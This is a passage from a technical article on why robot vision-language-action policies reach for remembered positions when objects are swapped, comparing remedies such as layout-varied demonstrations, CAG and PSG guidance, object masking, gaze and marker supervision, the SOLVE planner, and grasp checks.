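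| salt | sugar | flour | rice |
| salt | rice | sugar | flour |
| sugar | flour | salt | rice |
| sugar | rice | salt | flour |
| sugar | rice | flour | salt |
| rice | flour | sugar | salt |
| rice | sugar | salt | flour |
| rice | sugar | flour | salt |

Requesting each jar 11 times in every layout takes 396 demonstrations and leaves four spare. Each jar is then fetched 33 times from each of its three permitted slots. Choosing a fixed slot for each jar's name would be right only a third of the time, and the name carries about 0.42 bits of information about the slot.

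1. **Check the pictures first.** Show someone the camera images at the resolution the policy will receive, and ask them to point to the sugar. If they can't, use larger or coloured labels.
2. **Move the jars within their slots.** Shift them by a few centimetres and vary the gaps, so that the policy doesn't see the same nine pictures repeatedly.
3. **Mix the recording order.** Record all the requests and layouts under the same range of lighting, camera positions and operators. Otherwise, the afternoon light might come to mean "rice".
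4. **Train on the varied data, with pairing if possible.** Pair each demonstration with another that has the same request but a different slot. Ordinary training is a reasonable start, since most of Chen and colleagues' gain came from the data.
5. **Test the excluded pairings.** Start from the original shelf, exchange the sugar with the rice and the salt with the flour, and ask for each jar in turn. All four jars are now in places where the policy has never seen them. Record the gripper's first close, and test the training layouts as well.
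6. **Train a small comparison policy.** Record another 100 demonstrations in the original layout, 25 per jar. In the UR5e study, a policy with 100 single-layout demonstrations did about as badly in new positions as one with 400, so a larger control is probably unnecessary.

If the arm chooses correctly in the nine training layouts but not in the new one, it may have memorised the layouts. The next demonstrations should then place the jars between or beyond the four slots.

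## Repair by changing the model or how it is run

Recording more demonstrations takes people and time, and someone who downloads a finished policy may have no way to retrain it. Other repairs do not change the demonstrated tasks. Some correct the robot's motion while it runs, and others change the policy's input or use a separate program to choose the object.

### Steering with two predictions

*Guidance* runs the same policy on the same picture more than once, leaving something out of one run. The difference between the predictions is an estimate of the effect of what was left out. The robot then moves as if that effect were stronger or weaker than it is. The policy's parameters do not change.

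Fang and colleagues withhold the whole instruction. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), computes

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{none}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{none}})$$

where $a_{\text{full}}$ is the predicted motion with the instruction and $a_{\text{none}}$ the predicted motion without it. Setting *ω* to 1 gives the ordinary motion. The setting for π0.5 is 1.5, which exaggerates the instruction's effect by half.

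This is a reasonable way to counter the scene shortcut, because the prediction made without an instruction reflects the habit, and the formula moves the arm away from that prediction. On LIBERO-CF's changed requests, CAG raised π0.5's average grounding rate from 30.8% to 40.5% and its success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%. OpenVLA-OFT's grounding rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.8%, perhaps because its motion depends so little on the instruction that the two predictions hardly differ, leaving little for the formula to amplify.

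A second version takes $a_{\text{none}}$ from a separate model trained without instructions. It brought π0.5 to 46.3% grounding and 21.7% success, but nearly doubled the memory needed, from 8.5 to 16.5 GB. Training one model for both purposes, by dropping instructions at random, gave a grounding rate of only 9.5% on the Spatial tasks, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary π0.5.

CAG can worsen errors caused by the instruction shortcut. Suppose the sugar has moved from slot three, on the right, to slot one, on the left, and that the arm would stay still without an instruction. Finding the sugar in the picture pulls the arm one unit left, but the remembered place pulls it three units right, so it moves two units right. All of that movement comes from the instruction, so if CAG exaggerates the instruction's effect by half, the arm moves three units right, towards the salt.

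Something like this seems to have happened with the alphabet soup in LIBERO. Zhang and colleagues found that, after a swap, CAG cut π0.5's reaches for the soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the gripper's first closes were on the butter, which stood where the soup had been during training. CAG helped with the orange juice, so its effect probably depends on which pull is stronger for a given object.

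### Separating the two pulls

Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), Zhang and colleagues' own method, measures the two pulls separately, using the two routes they had blocked in earlier experiments. At every small step of flow matching, it replaces the predicted velocity *v* with

$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d, \qquad a = 5,\; b = 1$$

$v_g$ is the part of the velocity that disappears when the main camera's image tokens can't read the noun phrases in the instruction. $v_d$ is the part that disappears when the action tokens can't read the instruction directly. With *b* = 1, the formula removes the direct route's effect entirely, and with *a* = 5 it adds the image route's effect five more times. In the jar example, this gives 2 + 5 × (−1) − 3 = −6, a strong movement towards the sugar, though real effects don't add up this neatly. PSG doesn't change how the gripper opens and closes.

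The table compares the methods on swaps in LIBERO's Object suite. One of them, Residual Semantic Steering (RSS), requires retraining and was introduced in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). RSS's developers reported its original-task figure, and Zhang and colleagues measured all the other figures.

| Method | Retraining | Reach after swaps | Success after swaps | Success on original tasks |
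|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | No | 22.0% | 16.6% | 96.7% |
| π0.5 with CAG | No | 26.6% | 16.4% | 87.7% |
| π0.5 with PSG | No | 52.6% | 40.8% | 95.2% |
| RSS | Yes | 78.8% | 54.8% | 96.6% |

PSG more than doubled both reach and success after swaps. In runs matched by start state, it gained 153 reaches over the unguided policy and lost none. Its score on the original tasks fell by 1.5 points, compared with nine for CAG. CAG's drop seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' report that performance on familiar tasks didn't fall on their real arm, but they used the version with a separate model and ran only ten trials per request. PSG also slows the robot somewhat, since each prediction takes about 0.25 seconds instead of 0.16.

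The developers chose *a* and *b* partly on tasks and start states that also appear in the final test, which could inflate the result. On the 280 episodes whose tasks and start states were both absent from the tuning, reach still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%. The exact weight made little difference. With *b* = 1, any *a* from 1 to 8 gave between 98 and 107 reaches in 200 episodes, compared with 42 without guidance. By the conservative criterion, reach rose from 14.0% to 46.4%.

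But PSG can amplify a correct location only if the model already computes it. For the milk, it raised reaches from 0 to 46 out of 50. For the barbecue sauce, whose name π0.5 doesn't reliably connect with the bottle, it added nothing. On π0, which seems to have lost the connection between names and objects in general, it produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes and no completed tasks.

Distance is another limit. For objects moved more than 30 cm in the Goal suite, PSG raised reach from 24% to 50%, but success only from 6% to 13%. Zhang and colleagues then replaced $v_g$ with a push towards the object's true position, which raised reach to 81% but success only to 18%. Even when the arm goes to the right object, it often can't complete the task, probably because no demonstration showed it how to do so from there.

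PSG also requires access to the model's attention layers and a network with the right two routes. CAG needs only the predicted motions, so it is much easier to try on an unfamiliar model.

### Why RSS does better is unclear

RSS trains the robot's model on many paraphrases of each instruction, written by a language model, so that "fetch the sugar" and "bring me the sugar jar" are paired with the same motion. When the robot runs, RSS contrasts the model's prediction with one made without the instruction, much as CAG does.

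Neither the paraphrases nor the steering obviously explains the result after swaps. If the sugar was always in slot three during training, every paraphrase is still paired with that slot, and the contrast used for steering has the same weakness as CAG's. The retraining itself may have helped, since the π0.5 that Chen and colleagues retrained on LIBERO's original demonstrations succeeded in about twice as many Object swaps as the released model. Retraining π0.5 on RSS's schedule without paraphrases or steering would show how much of the gain comes from the method.

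On Goal swaps, however, RSS reached only 66.8% of the targets, compared with 75.8% for the unguided π0.5 and 87.0% for PSG.

Zhan and colleagues tested changes to the wording of instructions, not to the positions of objects, and one of their results looks like a warning. When the instruction was something like "Do something", their π0.5 completed the original task in 70.6% of episodes with RSS and 46.9% without it. They count this as robustness, though they also say that RSS may hesitate when a request is too vague. But a robot that fetches the usual item when nobody has named one is using the scene shortcut, and this one did so more often with RSS than without it.

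Better instruction following doesn't guarantee better results on moved objects either. Zhang and colleagues also tested a policy trained with APT, a method for improving how VLAs follow instructions. It reached 50.1% of the newly requested objects, compared with 44.6% for the released π0.5, but only 12.4% of the swapped ones in the Object suite, compared with 22.0% for π0.5.

### Hiding everything but the target

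A designer can also keep the wrong jars out of the policy's sight. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, place a separate vision system between the cameras and the policy:

1. **Outline the objects.** A segmentation network traces each object in both camera pictures, and the software writes a number on each outline.
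2. **Choose by name.** A vision-language model lists the things that the instruction mentions and picks their numbers in the main picture.
3. **Match the wrist picture.** The same model finds those things in the wrist camera's picture, using cut-outs from the main picture as references.
4. **Hide the rest.** The software blanks out everything else and replaces the remaining pixels with estimates of depth, which keep an object's shape but discard its colour and label.

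The policy then learns from these simplified pictures and acts on them. It was trained on 2,000 demonstrations on a real robot arm, each with one grocery item and a bin. The table shows π0's success rates as the researchers added parts of the system.

| What π0 receives | Four other objects present | "Left", "middle" or "right" object | Objects not in training, four others present |
|---|---|---|---|
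| Ordinary pictures | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Relevant objects, found separately in each picture | 71% | 37% | 57% |
| Relevant objects, matched between pictures | 83% | 70% | 70% |
| The same, as depth | 85% | 73% | 78% |

Most of the gain comes from hiding the other objects, and depth helps mainly with unfamiliar ones. The comparison with ordinary π0 is less fair than it looks, because every demonstration had only one item on the table. The policy could succeed by taking whatever was there and never had to choose. The vision system works by making each crowded table look like the single-object scenes the policy learned from.

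For the same reason, these results don't show whether the method fixes reliance on location. If the single jar had always stood in slot three, the rule "go to slot three" would fit the simplified pictures as well as the ordinary ones. Training can favor following the jar over going to slot three only if the jar's position varies across the demonstrations.

When the requested object was alone on the table, hiding the background barely reduced success, and all the policies succeeded at least 80% of the time. Hiding the background increased the average time for a full attempt from 26.5 to 29.8 seconds. This was after some work to speed up the vision system, which ran its vision-language model on two extra graphics processors.

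### Removing the joint readings

Most policies also receive the arm's own joint readings. A policy can use these and an instruction to work out how far the gripper is from slot three without using the camera. If a designer removes the readings, the policy has to get that information from the camera images.

Removing the joint readings could stop an arm from replaying fixed coordinates, but it does not change how the policy chooses a jar. A policy can pick out the third jar from the left as easily as it can pick out a label. Removing the readings would probably not have fixed π0.5's errors in the swap-and-shift trials, since those weren't blind replay. The original OpenVLA takes only one camera image and an instruction, with no joint readings, and it still went to familiar places in the tests by Pang and colleagues.

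### Gaze and markers

A person who demonstrates a task knows why they reached where they did, and some methods try to record part of that reason. *GABRIL* uses an eye tracker. It adds a penalty to the usual imitation loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \lambda\,\lVert m(o) - g \rVert^2$$

Here *g* is a map of where the person was looking, *m(o)* is a map of where the network's image features are most active, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The robot needs no eye tracker once training ends. The method's gain over behavioural cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's in Atari games and 76% larger in a driving simulator. Neither setting involves choosing between objects that have changed places.

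Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, start from an example closer to the jars. A person teaches a robot to pick up a coffee cup, and a bowl always stands to the left of the cup. The robot could learn to reach for the cup or to reach beside the bowl. If the cup is at *c* and the bowl at *b* = *c* − 10 cm, every rule of the form

$$x = \lambda c + (1-\lambda)(b + 10)$$

gives the right place to reach, *x*, in every demonstration, whatever the value of *λ* (a new quantity here, the share of the decision that rests on the cup). If someone then moves the bowl by 20 cm and leaves the cup alone, the arm misses by (1 − *λ*) × 20 cm. More demonstrations of the same kind can't determine *λ*. Dai and colleagues derive the general version for linear policies, where any error in the weights that cancels out on the training data goes unnoticed.

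Their remedy is to have the teacher stick small printed markers on the objects that matter and name the important things aloud. The markers took users less than 15 seconds to attach. Training happens in two steps:

- A network learns from pictures that show only the marked or named objects, and part of its output has to match the markers' positions.
- A further network learns to produce the same output from complete pictures, so that the robot can work without markers or spoken hints.

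Dai and colleagues report more success with this method than with several others, particularly in unfamiliar situations. In principle, though, the original problem could return in the second step, because the bowl is visible again and still predicts where the cup is. The further network could therefore learn to find the cup by the bowl.

Gaze and markers can't help much when the shelf never changes. If the sugar jar is always in slot three, the teacher's gaze and the jar's marker always indicate slot three, so a network can match both signals by highlighting the same part of the picture every time. These methods are better suited to a misleading cue somewhere else in the picture, such as a bowl or a dashboard light.

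### Locating the object before moving

A more drastic change is to find the sugar in the current picture and then send the arm to that point. The contact policies of Cui and colleagues work this way, with a person or a vision-language model marking the point. By 2026, general-purpose language models could do the whole job, including planning the motion.

In *SOLVE*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a language model that has not been trained on demonstrations receives the camera pictures and the request. It picks a few pixels, such as points on the rim of a cup, and a measuring tool returns their positions in space. The model then writes up to five gripper positions, and a motion planner moves the arm through them in straight lines. The model receives new pictures before continuing.

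With GPT-6 Astra as the language model, SOLVE completed 74.5% of episodes on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, compared with 6.9% for π0.5. On RoboLab, SOLVE completed 84.5% with a cheaper model, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. On a real arm, SOLVE completed 75 of 85 episodes across 16 tasks. An episode in simulation cost $1.70 on average with GPT-6 Astra or $0.50 with the cheaper model, and an episode on the real arm took 6.6 minutes.

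These scores count finished tasks, so they don't show how often the model chose the wrong object. But the design makes the instruction shortcut unlikely, because no training has tied the word "sugar" to slot three and the planner targets whatever point the model has measured.

Written advice can still carry details of old layouts. SOLVE keeps notes on its own attempts, and the researchers had to forbid rules containing numbers specific to one layout. As notes accumulated over 20 rounds, success rose from 59.8% to 69.0%, then fell to 65.6% as notes about the latest episode replaced general lessons.

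SOLVE's planner must go to the marked location, but a learned policy that receives a marked or simplified picture might still go to the old location, just as π0.5 can find an object and reach elsewhere. Such a policy therefore needs its own swap test.

If the arm does follow the mark, the choice of object depends on the detector, which may confuse two similar jars or miss a label that faces away. In the system by Vo and colleagues, the segmentation network sometimes merged neighbouring objects in dense clutter, and an outline could include both the target and objects in front of it. Because that system passes only depth to the policy, the policy couldn't distinguish salt from sugar in identical jars and so couldn't correct a mistake.

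Using a detector is still worthwhile in most cases, because an engineer can test it on photographs alone and an operator can see which jar it has marked before the arm moves.

SOLVE still makes grasping errors. Li, Zhou and colleagues had a language model sort its failures on RoboDojo by cause. The model classed more than three quarters as slipped grasps, empty grasps or inaccurate placements, and attributed none mainly to a wrong measurement of position.

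### Catching a wrong pick in use

A robot running any policy can compare the object with the request before it closes the gripper, or read the label afterwards. Few studies seem to have measured how well such checks work on robots like these.

In the closest test, Vo and colleagues put one object on the table and asked for a different one, so the right response was to leave the object alone. π0.5 did so at most about 40% of the time, and the other ordinary VLAs about 10% to 15%. With the vision system in front, π0 and π0-FAST did so about 95% of the time, presumably because the system found nothing that matched the name and gave the policy an image of an empty table. The requested object was never present, so the test doesn't cover the case where sugar is in slot one and salt in slot three.

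A check before the grasp needn't take long. That system's vision-language model took 0.41 seconds to match objects in the wrist picture, while a pick lasts about half a minute. But the wrist camera sees objects from above or at odd angles, and Vo and colleagues found that looking for a named object directly in its view was unreliable. Comparing the view with a reference picture of the jar should work better. For medicines, scanning a barcode after the grasp is probably safer still, though it requires holding each bottle up to a reader.

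Suppose a robot takes the wrong jar in 200 of 1,000 requests, and a check catches 95% of the wrong jars but also rejects 5% of the right ones. The robot then delivers 770 jars, of which 10 are wrong, and stops on the other 230 requests. The error rate among delivered jars falls from 20% to 1.3%, but almost a quarter of the requests still have to be handled some other way.

Checks can also use up the available time. SOLVE's early notes sometimes included advice to verify more, and the model then ran out of steps, so the researchers required every check to have a limit. The checker should also be independent of the system that chose the jar, because a model that has just mistaken salt for sugar may well approve its own choice.

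Trying again is unlikely to help with this fault. For six of the ten objects in Zhang and colleagues' swap test, π0.5 never reached the moved object in 50 attempts. A robot with the same fault would put the salt back in slot three and pick it up again. After a failed check, it needs a different way to choose the object, such as a detector that marks the sugar or a person who points to it.
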